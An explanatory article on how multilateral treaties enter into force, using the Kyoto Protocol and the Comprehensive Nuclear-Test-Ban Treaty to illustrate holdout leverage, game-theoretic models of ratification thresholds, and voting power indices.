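# Pivotal ratifiers and holdout leverage in treaties with entry-into-force thresholds

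## How treaties enter into force and who can hold them up

A treaty among many states usually does not bind them when they sign it. Each state must then ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound. The treaty enters into force, and so starts to bind the states that have ratified it, only when enough of them have done so. The entry threshold is the clause that sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify. A state whose ratification is hard to replace under that clause can ask for something in exchange for ratifying, or can keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone else.

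By 2004, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions, needed Russia's ratification to enter into force. That May, the European Union backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and dropped a demand about Russian energy prices, and Russia pledged to move ahead with ratification, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). The protocol was in force within nine months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179, but nine of the 44 states whose ratification is required have not ratified, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

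The two treaties have different thresholds, and the states that stayed out had different reasons for doing so. Popularity does not explain the contrast, because both treaties had wide support.

### From agreed text to binding law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text, which does not yet bind any state. At an international conference, adoption requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Governments then sign the treaty, but under most multilateral treaties, signing only indicates that a government intends to seek consent at home. The government then asks its parliament, or whatever body its constitution names, for approval.

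The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* explains that ratification under national law and ratification between states are separate acts, and that only the second counts internationally. A state ratifies internationally by depositing a signed instrument with the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties. Acceptance, approval and accession have the same effect as ratification. There is generally no deadline, so a state that signs a treaty and then does nothing for decades has broken no rule about timing.

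Russia joined the Kyoto Protocol almost seven years after states adopted it on 11 December 1997. Russia signed on 11 March 1999, four days before the signature period closed, according to the United Nations treaty record. The European Commission (2004) welcomed the vote for ratification in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 22 October 2004. President Vladimir Putin signed the bill on 4 November, RFE/RL (2004) reported. This completed ratification under Russian law, but Russia did not count toward the threshold until 18 November, when Secretary-General Kofi Annan received its instrument of ratification in Nairobi. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. The United States had signed in November 1998, four months before Russia, but never ratified, so the protocol has never bound it.

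Article 24 of the Vienna Convention lets negotiators decide how many deposits a treaty needs to enter into force. The treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text provides or that the negotiating states agree. If there is no such provision or agreement, it enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented, which gives each of them a veto. According to the United Nations handbook on final clauses (2003), this default has never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. Nearly any threshold gives a single reluctant state less power than the default would. Under Article 24, the entry-into-force clause also applies from the adoption of the text, before the treaty binds any state.

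Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is "not unduly delayed".

The Article 18 duty is a weak substitute for a treaty in force. A signatory can end it by sending a notice, as the United States and Israel both did for the International Criminal Court. The convention also doesn't say how many years count as undue delay, so after three decades, states that ratified the test ban early arguably no longer owe it anything under Article 18. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed the test ban, so the article has never applied to them.

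### Three kinds of threshold

The simplest rule is a count threshold, which any sufficiently large group of states can meet. Under Article 15 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty enters into force 90 days after the fiftieth instrument of ratification, acceptance, approval or accession is deposited. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. The fiftieth instrument was deposited on 24 October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Because only 50 states were needed, 72 of those that voted for the treaty could have declined to join without blocking it.

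The number of ratifications required varies by treaty. Two is the standard in the International Labour Organization's drafting guide, *Final provisions of Conventions*, while the 2003 tobacco control convention needed forty and the statute of the International Criminal Court sixty. A threshold based only on the number of ratifications gives any one state little power to delay a treaty, but it also lets the treaty enter into force without the states whose conduct it is meant to govern. For example, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is in force, but no state that possesses nuclear weapons has joined it.

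Drafters who want to avoid that outcome can use a weighted threshold, which requires ratifiers to account for a set share of some total. Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol combined a count with a weight. It required ratification by at least 55 parties to the 1992 UN climate convention, including Annex I parties (the industrialised and former communist states) that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Article 21 of the 2015 *Paris Agreement* uses the same two numbers but applies the percentage to global greenhouse gas emissions, requiring at least 55 parties that account for at least an estimated 55 per cent of them.

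The choice of which emissions count toward the total matters as much as the percentage required. Under Kyoto's rule, China had no weight because it was outside Annex I, and Russia had about 17 per cent. In the official list for Paris, which the climate convention (UNFCCC) secretariat published with the agreement, China has 20.09 per cent, the United States 17.89 and Russia 7.53. These shares are legal weights more than measurements, since China's figure dates from 2005 and the American one from 2013, and according to a note on the list, the total is not an accurate estimate of global emissions.

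The strictest of the three is a named-state requirement, under which every state on a list must ratify. The test-ban treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications (Article XIV). These states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and had nuclear research or power reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ratifications by other states cannot replace a missing one. A named-state requirement can also be modest. For example, the statutes of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (1983) required ratification by 24 states, including the host.

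Some treaties can enter into force only once particular categories of state have joined. According to the same United Nations handbook, this requirement is meant to ensure that states with a large interest in the subject, the main funders and states crucial to carrying the treaty out take part from the start, but it normally delays entry into force.

### Pivotal and indispensable states

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, produce 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of some pollutant. A treaty among them enters into force once its ratifiers account for at least 65 per cent. The margin, or the share that can stay outside without blocking entry into force, is then 100 − 65 = 35 per cent.

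A state is indispensable if the other willing states cannot meet the threshold even if all of them ratify. This is true of any state whose share is larger than the margin minus the shares of all states that have refused for good. At the start, only A is indispensable, because its share of 40 is larger than the margin of 35.

A state is pivotal if its ratification decides whether the threshold is met, given which states have already ratified. If those states hold a share *S* and the threshold is *q*, a state with share *w* is pivotal when *S* < *q* ≤ *S* + *w*. Whether a state is indispensable depends instead on which others are still willing to ratify.

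| Situation | Share ratified | Pivotal | Indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D have ratified; B and C are undecided | 50% | B and C | A |
| A and D have ratified; B has refused for good | 50% | C | A, C and D |
| Only A has ratified; B has refused for good | 40% | nobody | A, C and D |

If C ratifies next in the first row, the total reaches 70 per cent and the treaty enters into force. C is the last state needed to reach the threshold, but it is not indispensable, because ratification by B would have the same effect. If C asked for a side payment (money or another benefit given to a state in return for ratifying), the others could turn to B, and the two might compete by asking for less.

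In the second row, B's refusal has used up 30 points of the margin, leaving only 5, which is less than any state's share. C now has no competitor, though nothing about C itself has changed. Russia's position under Kyoto improved in much the same way. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* recounts that Russia became vital to the protocol after President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001.

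State A's ratification is necessary in every row, but State A has no leverage because it has already ratified. It would have had to ask for concessions before ratifying.

The third row resembles the test-ban treaty. C and D are both indispensable, but neither is pivotal, since C alone would bring the total only to 60 per cent and D alone to 50. Each of the nine missing Annex 2 states is likewise indispensable but not pivotal. A government that persuaded one of them to ratify would still need the other eight before the treaty could enter into force. Kyoto's supporters in 2004 were in a much better position, since they needed only a deal with Russia to meet the threshold.

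A wide margin protected the Paris Agreement from holdouts. States accounting for up to 45 per cent of emissions could stay out, and China and the United States together account for 37.98 per cent, so their joint refusal alone would not have blocked the agreement. It would, however, have reduced the margin to 7.02 points, making Russia, with 7.53 per cent, indispensable.

### Three reasons for not ratifying

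A holdout is a party that withholds its required consent, either to gain better terms or because it does not want the deal. Some states that have yet to ratify are just waiting for another state to act.

Some states hold out for concessions even though they could accept the treaty as it stands and would probably ratify it without any if they were sure that none were on offer. In April 2004 the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute, described Kyoto as a "big, valuable card" for Russia in its trade talks with the European Union. Aleksei Kokorin of the World Wildlife Fund, whose account appears in the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*, said that Russia's economic ministry wanted to use ratification as a bargaining chip for WTO membership, while the energy ministry favoured ratifying.

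Other states dislike the treaty itself. India refused to join a consensus on the test-ban text in 1996, and UNODA records two main objections. The draft did not commit the nuclear-weapon states to eliminating their weapons within a set time, and India considered the entry-into-force clause contrary to customary international law. That clause required ratification by 44 listed states, including India. A trade concession would not address either objection.

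A state may also hold out because it is waiting for another state to ratify. Russia ratified the test-ban treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. If that reason is sincere, American ratification would bring Russia back, but third countries cannot provide that. Two states that are each waiting for the other can stay out indefinitely even if both would accept the treaty.

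All three look the same from outside. The public record shows only that a state has not deposited its instrument of ratification, and because there is no deadline, its government need not explain why. A government that does explain has reasons not to be fully candid. A state that wants something in return for ratifying benefits from sounding like a principled objector, since reluctance brings a better offer. A state that will never ratify may prefer to blame a rival or keep discussing terms, because refusing openly would lose it goodwill.

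Putin's remarks on the day of the 2004 trade deal are hard to interpret for this reason. He said that the two issues were not linked, but also that the Union's concession "cannot but affect positively our position on the Kyoto Protocol", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*. Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004) reported that he would not promise ratification because it was a matter for parliament. He may have been unsure how parliament would vote, or he may have wanted to keep some leverage for later.

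Making a holdout state an offer is an imperfect way to find out whether its objections are sincere. If the state refuses, it may object to the treaty or may only be hoping for more. If it accepts, it may have been bluffing, or the payment may have covered a real cost. Other governments also see what it received, and those that have not yet ratified can ask for the same.

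## Game models of thresholds and of the price of a decisive consent

Governments write entry-into-force thresholds knowing that a threshold may give one of them leverage over the rest. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can explain why they accept that risk and roughly how much a decisive ratification is worth. An example with ten identical states illustrates most of the reasoning.

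Each of the ten states can restrain itself, for instance by cutting a pollutant. Restraint lowers that state's payoff by 6 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. If *k* states restrain themselves, each of them gets *k* − 6 and each of the others gets *k*. Whatever the other nine do, a state that restrains itself ends up 5 worse off than if it had not, so no state does and all ten get 0. If all ten restrained themselves, each would get 4. The obstacle is free-riding, which means enjoying the benefits of others' restraint without restraining oneself.

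### Why states accept thresholds

If a treaty bound each state as soon as it ratified, no state would ratify, because joining would still cost it a net 5. Now suppose the treaty enters into force only once seven states have ratified. With six ratifications it binds nobody, and everyone still gets 0. When a seventh state ratifies, it and the six earlier ratifiers gain 1 each, and the three outsiders gain 7 each. None of the seven would have done better by staying out, because the treaty would then have failed and left it with 0. No outsider would gain by joining either, because its payoff would fall from 7 to 2.

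Under the threshold, each member has to exercise restraint only if six others do too, so a state that ratifies early loses nothing if no others follow. But if every government expects the others to stay out, ratifying alone achieves nothing, and all ten may leave the treaty unratified.

Economists who model environmental treaties without a threshold usually predict that very few countries will join. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace this result to work from the early 1990s in which typically only two or three countries join. With the cost and benefit functions most later authors chose, at most four join, however many countries there are. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, pointed out that such models cannot explain treaties with high participation, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer,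 and listed a minimum participation clause among the possible fixes.

*The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (Courtois and Haeringer 2005) models identical countries deciding whether to ratify a treaty that sets a minimum level of pollution abatement. Every ratification lapses if the number of ratifying countries falls short of a threshold. The threshold determines how many countries join, and treaties of many sizes can enter into force, including one that all countries join. Countries outside the treaty abate less than they would without it, but total abatement still rises.

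### How high to set the threshold

In the ten-state example, a higher threshold produces a larger total gain. The last column of the table shows what would happen if one required state refused and the remaining ratifiers went ahead.

| Threshold | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together | Each remaining member gets if one state refuses and the rest go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
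| 7 | 1 | 7 | 28 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 36 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | (none) | 40 | 3 |

A threshold of ten ends free-riding, since no state can enjoy the treaty from outside, but it also makes all ten states indispensable. If one state refuses, though, the other nine would each gain 3 by signing a new treaty with a threshold of nine. A state that foresees this will refuse, because it would then get 9 as an outsider instead of 4 as a member. The threshold of ten therefore works only if each state believes that the others would go without a treaty. A threshold of seven does not depend on that belief, because six states would gain nothing by signing a treaty without the seventh.

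In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009), countries choose the threshold themselves. They first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. The outcome is a treaty that only some countries join, held together by a threshold. In their 2003 working paper, Carraro and colleagues stressed that all countries often agree to such a rule even when some of them do not intend to sign. This is unsurprising given the ten-state example, in which a state that plans to stay out gains 7 from a treaty that could not exist without the threshold.

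When states differ in strength, they also bargain over the threshold itself. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, found that requiring full participation would be efficient, but that a country with bargaining power may secure a threshold that leaves it room to free-ride. In the ten-state example, a state that gets the threshold lowered from ten to nine and then stays out raises its own payoff from 4 to 9, while each of the nine members' payoffs falls from 4 to 3. The state receives no side payment, and it uses its leverage before any state ratifies. Weaker states have reason to want full participation, and a worldwide survey of climate negotiators, *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership requirements.

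Governments may also not know each other's costs when they draft a treaty, and a treaty with a high threshold can then fail because a few states turn out to dislike it. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, studied minimum ratification levels for an agreement on the greenhouse effect. They found that the best level was reasonably robust to changes in circumstances and that a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects. According to Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, the best threshold in simulations, as a share of all countries, changed little with the number of countries or with costs, but depended on how benefits varied from country to country.

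Kohnz's own model has the same payoffs as the ten-state example, except that a state's cost of restraint can be low or high and each state learns only its own cost before deciding whether to ratify. If even the high cost is below the number of states, universal restraint benefits everyone. A threshold of 100 per cent is then best and can achieve full restraint, as long as the low cost is above 1, so that no state would restrain itself without a treaty. If the high cost exceeds the number of states, high-cost states never ratify, and the best threshold is the lowest one at which low-cost states are still willing to ratify.

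One of Kohnz's numerical cases shows why the threshold cannot go lower. There are seven states, the low cost is 4, and each state has an even chance of having it. Consider a low-cost state facing a threshold of five:

- If exactly four of the six others ratify, its ratification is pivotal and gains it 5 − 4 = 1. The chance of this is 15/64.
- If five or six others ratify, the treaty enters into force anyway, and joining costs it a net 3. The chance of this is 7/64.

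The expected loss of 21/64 is larger than the expected gain of 15/64, so the state stays out, as does every other state in its position. With a threshold of six, the state has a 6/64 chance of gaining 2 from a pivotal ratification and a 1/64 chance of losing 3 from an unnecessary one, so it ratifies. Six is therefore the best threshold if low-cost states either all ratify or all stay out. It is still a poor threshold, because at least six of the seven states will have low costs only about 6 per cent of the time. Kohnz notes that a threshold of five would do slightly better if low-cost states ratified with a probability of about 0.85 instead of always.

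The models of Kohnz and of Courtois and Haeringer rule out payments between states. Black and colleagues and Carraro and colleagues concentrate on the threshold and the decision to join, while in the model of Weikard and colleagues the strong country's reward is a place outside the treaty. A model can show the price of a ratification only if it lets states pay one another. *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule* (Li, Fujita and Zhang, 2024) allows payments from a group of "supporters", who stay outside the treaty and commit to paying other countries to join.

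### The price of the seventh ratification

In the earlier example of ten states and a threshold of seven, six states have ratified, three have refused for good, and one is undecided. The undecided state is both pivotal and indispensable. Its ratification would give the six earlier ratifiers 1 each and the three outsiders 7 each, a total of 27 for the other nine. The undecided state would itself gain 1, so the joint gain is 28.

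The nine other states would pay up to 27 rather than lose the treaty, and the undecided state would pay up to 1 to have it. Any payment between those limits leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be without a deal. If they split the joint gain of 28 equally, each side ends up with 14. The undecided state already gets 1 from the treaty, so the others pay it 13 and keep 27 − 13 = 14. In general, if the others gain *G* and the undecided state gains *g*, an equal split implies a payment of (*G* − *g*)/2.

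The payment is more than twice the state's cost of restraint, which is 6, because it reflects what the consent is worth to everyone else. A state that gains less from the treaty can also ask for more. If restraint cost this state 8 instead of 6, it would lose 1 by joining, and the equal-split payment would rise from 13 to 14.

The payment of 13 depends on the nine others acting as a single buyer, though each would prefer someone else to pay. If only the six earlier ratifiers contributed, they would gain 6 and pay 2.5. If only the three outsiders contributed, they would gain 21 and pay 10. Although an outsider benefits most, one that has refused to restrain itself may not be eager to pay another state to do so. Li and colleagues apply their threshold, a minimum number of supporters, to this problem.

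An equal split is also only one way to divide the gain. Grabisch and colleagues follow a treaty as countries join or leave it one at a time. They credit each country with the change in the members' joint payoff when it moves, then average these changes over the possible sequences, weighting each sequence by its probability. This generalises the Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. In a single sequence for the ten-state treaty, the seventh ratifier would get credit for the entire 7 that the members gain, and the first six would get none. Averaging over sequences removes this advantage, since any state might have been seventh. Grabisch and colleagues cite the literature on thresholds but model a cost of leaving the treaty instead, and find that it can make larger groups stable.

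### Several candidates for one place

Now suppose six states have ratified and the other four are undecided. Any one of the four can bring the treaty into force, so they can compete by asking for less in return for ratifying.

Competition among the candidates lowers the price from 13 to about 6, leaving aside any contribution the losing candidates make. A candidate that accepts a payment *p* ends up with 1 + *p*, while one that lets a rival take the deal ends up with 7, so undercutting makes sense only while *p* is above 6. If only members had received the treaty's benefits, the losing candidates would have got nothing and the price would have fallen further.

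Without payments, a treaty can be less likely to enter into force with several candidates than with one. A sole remaining candidate ratifies because it gets 1 from ratifying and 0 from waiting. With four candidates, each would prefer another to ratify. If all four decide simultaneously and none has a reason to act differently from the rest, they can end up ratifying at random. Each is indifferent between ratifying and waiting when 1 = 6 × (the chance that at least one of the other three ratifies). That chance must therefore be 1/6, so each state ratifies with a probability of about 6 per cent, and the treaty enters into force about 22 per cent of the time. The four could do better by agreeing on who should ratify, but each would want another state to be chosen.

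Having states decide publicly, one after another, solves this coordination problem but leaves the last states to bear the costs of ratifying. If all ten states decide in turn and everyone knows the costs, the first state declines because the other nine can supply the seven ratifications needed. The second and third decline for the same reason. The treaty then needs all seven remaining states, so they ratify and gain 1 each, while the first three gain 7 each.

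Uncertainty about costs makes this less reliable. In Kohnz's model, when high-cost states never join, an early low-cost state may decline to ratify in the hope that enough later states will, and the treaty then fails if too few of them have low costs. Even when the treaty succeeds, ratifications stop at the threshold if states decide in turn, whereas states deciding simultaneously often exceed it. Kohnz found that the expected total gain is lower when states decide in turn, for any threshold at or above the best one for simultaneous decisions.

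When states can be paid to ratify, being late becomes an advantage. The last states cannot leave the burden to others, but no other state can replace them, so they can demand payment for ratifying. Kohnz suggests that late ratifiers could exploit states that have already committed themselves, and gives Denmark as an example. The European Union wanted all its members to ratify the Kyoto Protocol by the Johannesburg summit of 2002, and Denmark threatened not to ratify unless its share of the Union's emissions reductions was lowered.

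### Several indispensable states

A treaty may need the consent of more than one holdout. Suppose that *m* indispensable states all name their prices at the same time. The states that want the treaty, the buyers, value it at some amount between 0 and 1. The holdouts do not know this amount and consider every value in the range equally likely. The buyers accept if the prices total no more than the treaty's value to them, and otherwise nobody gets anything. For simplicity, assume that the holdouts lose nothing by ratifying.

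If the other holdouts ask for a total of *P* and one holdout asks for *p*, the deal succeeds with probability 1 − *P* − *p*. That holdout's expected receipts are

*p*(1 − *P* − *p*),

which are largest when *p* = (1 − *P*)/2. If all *m* holdouts ask for the same price, then *P* = (*m* − 1)*p*, and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1/(*m* + 1).

The prices add up to *m*/(*m* + 1), so the deal succeeds with probability 1/(*m* + 1).

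| | One holdout | Nine holdouts, separately | Nine holdouts, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price each asks | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/18 |
| Total price | 1/2 | 9/10 | 1/2 |
| Chance of a deal | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| Expected receipts of each holdout | 1/4 | 1/100 | 1/36 |
| Expected gain of the buyers | 1/8 | 1/200 | 1/8 |

Nine Annex 2 states have yet to ratify the test-ban treaty. In the model, each of nine separate holdouts asks for much less than a single holdout would, but the deal is one-fifth as likely. A holdout that raises its price keeps all of the increase if the deal goes through, while all nine share the loss if it fails. If the nine agreed on a joint price of 1/2, both they and the buyers would do better. In a worse equilibrium, every holdout asks for 1 or more, so none can rescue the deal by lowering only its own price.

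Having the holdouts name their prices in public, one after another, does not help. Each asks for half of what the earlier ones have left, so the first asks for 1/2, the second for 1/4 and the third for 1/8. The chance of a deal halves with each additional holdout, falling to 1 in 512 with nine.

The calculation assumes that the holdouts set the terms. If the buyers could instead make one final offer to all nine, they would need to pay almost nothing, because these holdouts lose nothing by ratifying. Drafters may also have reason to accept several vetoes despite the danger. Macé and Treibich (2017), in *Optimal Voting Rules under Participation Constraints*, showed that when nobody can enforce a group's decisions, giving some countries a veto can make it easier to keep them cooperating.

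### When a threat to refuse is credible

The seventh state in the ten-state example asks for 13, but it would gain 1 by ratifying without payment. If the others could make a single final offer of no payment, it would accept, because refusing would leave it with 0. A state for which restraint costs 8 would sincerely refuse the same offer. Under an equal split the two states would receive almost the same amount, 13 and 14, but the seventh state's claim to 13 depends entirely on how the bargaining proceeds.

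A state that gains from the treaty can threaten to delay ratification rather than refuse forever. Since most treaties set no deadline for ratification, the others can rarely make a truly final offer. Suppose the two sides take turns making offers and each values a gain less the later it comes. In the standard solution, when offers can follow one another quickly, each side's share of the joint gain is proportional to the other side's discount rate. If both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year, they split the joint gain of 28 equally and the payment is 13. If the others discount at 15 per cent and the state at 5, the state gets three-quarters, or 21, of which 20 is payment. If the rates are reversed, the payment drops to 6. A coalition becomes more impatient when it publicly sets itself a date for entry into force, as the European Union did before Johannesburg.

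A government can also try to limit its own freedom to concede. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that negotiators can gain by making public statements that would be embarrassing to abandon, or by sending delegates with authority to accept only certain terms. Such a commitment may fail, for instance if new information gives the government an excuse to reconsider. Hanken School of Economics' *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays* gives Turkey's public stance on NATO enlargement as an example of the tactic.

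In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, three or more players divide a fixed sum. At the start of each round, every player may declare a minimum share, and each declaration holds with a certain probability. One player, chosen at random, then proposes a division. If the rules require unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone demands so much that a deal is possible only if at most one declaration holds. A player that lowered its demand enough to make a deal more likely would end up with less. If each declaration has an even chance of holding, the chance of agreement in any given round is 50 per cent with three players and about 1 per cent with ten. An earlier version, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2020), found that unanimity does more damage when the gaps between rounds are long.

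The delay disappears if the rules require the consent of all but one player. The proposer can then leave out the player with the highest demand, so each player has a reason to demand slightly less than the others. This strongly supports leaving at least some margin in a threshold, but it applies best to treaties that benefit only members, because a player left out of the deal in this model gets nothing. In the ten-state example, an outsider gets 7 and a member gets 1, so a state may willingly demand enough to be left out.

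Laboratory subjects do use commitments to refuse, although less aggressively than theory predicts, according to *Commitment in sequential bargaining*.

Private information can make a refusal believable without any public commitment. Suppose the others do not know whether restraint costs the seventh state 6 or 12. At a cost of 12 it would lose 5 by joining, so it would need at least 5 in compensation. If the others can make only one offer, they can offer nothing, which succeeds only if the cost is 6, or offer 5, which succeeds either way. Offering 5 leaves them with 22 for certain, while offering nothing gives them 27 times the probability that the cost is 6. Offering 5 is therefore better for them if they think the chance that the cost is 12 is above about 19 per cent. A state whose cost is really 6 then collects 5 for a ratification it would have given for free. Kohnz raises the same difficulty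 with payments.

If the others can raise their offer after a refusal, a low-cost state has reason to refuse the first offer to look like a high-cost one. Miettinen and Vanberg describe models of this kind of imitation, in which negotiators hold out to look like someone who never gives way. Some of these models predict inefficient delay and others do not. Most cover only two parties, because with more parties each must track its beliefs about every other.

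A reputation for refusing is most valuable to a state that expects to be pivotal again. If the seventh state turns down the treaty, it gives up only the 1 it would have gained. Refusing would be worthwhile if the state saw a better than 1 in 13 chance that this would convince others to pay it 13 the next time. The buyers also have a reputation to consider, because paying 13 now may raise the price of the next ratification they need.

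## Measuring each state's decisiveness with voting power indices

A state's leverage depends on whether its ratification is pivotal, but negotiators drafting a threshold do not yet know which states will ratify or in what order. A voting power index estimates in advance how often each state would be pivotal. Researchers developed these indices for councils and legislatures with weighted votes. A treaty with a weighted threshold has the same structure, with ratifications in place of votes and emissions or tonnage in place of voting weights.

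A state's voting weight alone can be misleading. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority was 12 votes. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) points out that Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference. The other five states all had even numbers of votes, so their votes could never total exactly 11, one short of a qualified majority.

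### The Banzhaf, Shapley–Shubik and Coleman measures

A state's Banzhaf index is based on a count of the combinations of decisions by the other states in which that state is pivotal. With *n* states, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. Dividing the count by that number gives the absolute index, which is the probability that the state is pivotal if each of the others decides by tossing a coin. Dividing the count by the sum of all the states' counts gives the normalised index, which adds up to 100 per cent across states. The American lawyer John Banzhaf published the idea in 1965, but the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose had already proposed the same measure (Felsenthal and Machover, *Voting Power Measurement*, 2004).

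The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, is the share of all possible orders of ratification in which a given state brings the total up to the threshold.

Le Tensorer and Merlin, in *On the Power Distribution among the Parties of the UNFCCC*, use the example of a company that decides by majority and whose shareholders A, B and C hold 49, 2 and 49 per cent. The Banzhaf counts are as follows:

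- A is pivotal if exactly one of B and C votes yes. If neither does, A's 49 per cent is not enough, and if both do, they already have 51. That makes two combinations out of four.
- B is pivotal if exactly one of A and C votes yes, since 49 + 2 = 51. That is also two out of four.
- C is in the same position as A.

Each shareholder therefore has an absolute index of 1/2 and a normalised index of 1/3. The Shapley–Shubik index uses the six possible orders in which the shareholders could vote yes. The second shareholder to vote yes always completes the majority, and each shareholder is second in two of the six orders, so each again has an index of 1/3. If A held 51 per cent instead, A would have all the power.

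The American sociologist James Coleman separated the ability to block a decision from the ability to bring one about. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman 1968) defines a member's power to prevent action as the share of successful coalitions that would fail if that member left. The company has four successful coalitions (AB, AC, BC and ABC), and A is pivotal in two of them, so A's power to prevent action is 1/2. The power to initiate action is the share of unsuccessful coalitions that would succeed if the member joined.

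The measures differ more in the earlier example, where states A, B, C and D produce 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a pollutant and the treaty enters into force once states producing 65 per cent have ratified. Five coalitions reach the threshold: AB, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD.

| State | Share of pollutant | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Power to prevent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 58.3% | 1 |
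| B | 30% | 30% | 25% | 0.6 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 8.3% | 0.2 |
| D | 10% | 10% | 8.3% | 0.2 |

C produces twice as much of the pollutant as D but has no more power, because each is pivotal only in the coalition ACD. A's power to prevent action is 1, which means A is indispensable.

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two main indices also rest on different ideas of power. The Banzhaf index measures influence over whether a decision passes, while the Shapley-Shubik index came from a theory about how players share a fixed prize. A treaty that limits pollution has no fixed prize for its members to divide, since outsiders benefit too, so the Banzhaf index is better suited to studying whether the treaty enters into force.

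One reason to use the Shapley–Shubik index when studying what a state can demand in return for ratifying is how it treats the pivotal member. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, explains that if the most enthusiastic members join first, the pivotal one is the least enthusiastic of those needed, and so the one that most needs to be won over with concessions. This describes a late ratifier fairly well, but the index treats every order as equally likely, so it gives no information about which states are actually reluctant.

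### Power under Kyoto's threshold

Researchers have concentrated on Kyoto's requirement of 55 per cent of Annex I emissions, because enough countries were willing to ratify to meet its other requirement of 55 ratifications. Wagner and Höhne (2001), in *Influence of national governments for or against the entry into force*, calculated Banzhaf indices after the United States announced it was withdrawing its support. They found that the United States' power was more than proportional to its emissions, while every other Annex I party's was less than proportional. Le Tensorer and Merlin give figures for each party.

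| Party | Share of 1990 emissions | Normalised Banzhaf | Power divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.02% | 50.84% | 1.45 |
| Russia | 16.62% | 9.24% | 0.56 |
| Japan | 7.84% | 6.51% | 0.83 |
| Germany | 7.11% | 5.87% | 0.83 |

Relative to its emissions, Russia had less power than any other party because its ratification mattered only in unusual combinations. If the United States ratified, the others had to supply about 19 more percentage points of emissions, and they had 46 even without Russia. With coin-toss decisions and the official emissions shares, they would reach the threshold without Russia about 72 per cent of the time, by a normal approximation. If the United States stayed out, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia, but it also needed nearly everyone else. Even with Russia in, the threshold would be met less than 2 per cent of the time. On the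 same approximation, Russia was pivotal in only about one in six of the coalitions that reached the threshold.

These figures treat each European country as a separate player, although the members of the European Union negotiated together. According to Le Tensorer and Merlin, counting the Union as one player reduces the American figure from 50.84 to 41.44 per cent. In *Who benefits from the US withdrawal of the Kyoto Protocol?*, Lahrach, Le Tensorer and Merlin (2005) concluded that the Union had offset American dominance by acting as a bloc, and that Japan and Russia gained power when the United States withdrew.

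### How the American withdrawal made Russia indispensable

The size of Russia's gain can be calculated by subtraction. In the official list of 1990 emissions that the UNFCCC published for applying the threshold, the United States has 36.1 per cent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5, Germany 7.4 and Australia 2.1. The threshold was 55 per cent, so it could be met without states holding up to 45 per cent of emissions. At the start, therefore, no single state was indispensable, not even the United States.

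| States staying out | Share still available | Margin left | Indispensable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45.0 points | None |
| United States | 63.9% | 8.9 points | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | 6.8 points | Russia, Japan and Germany |

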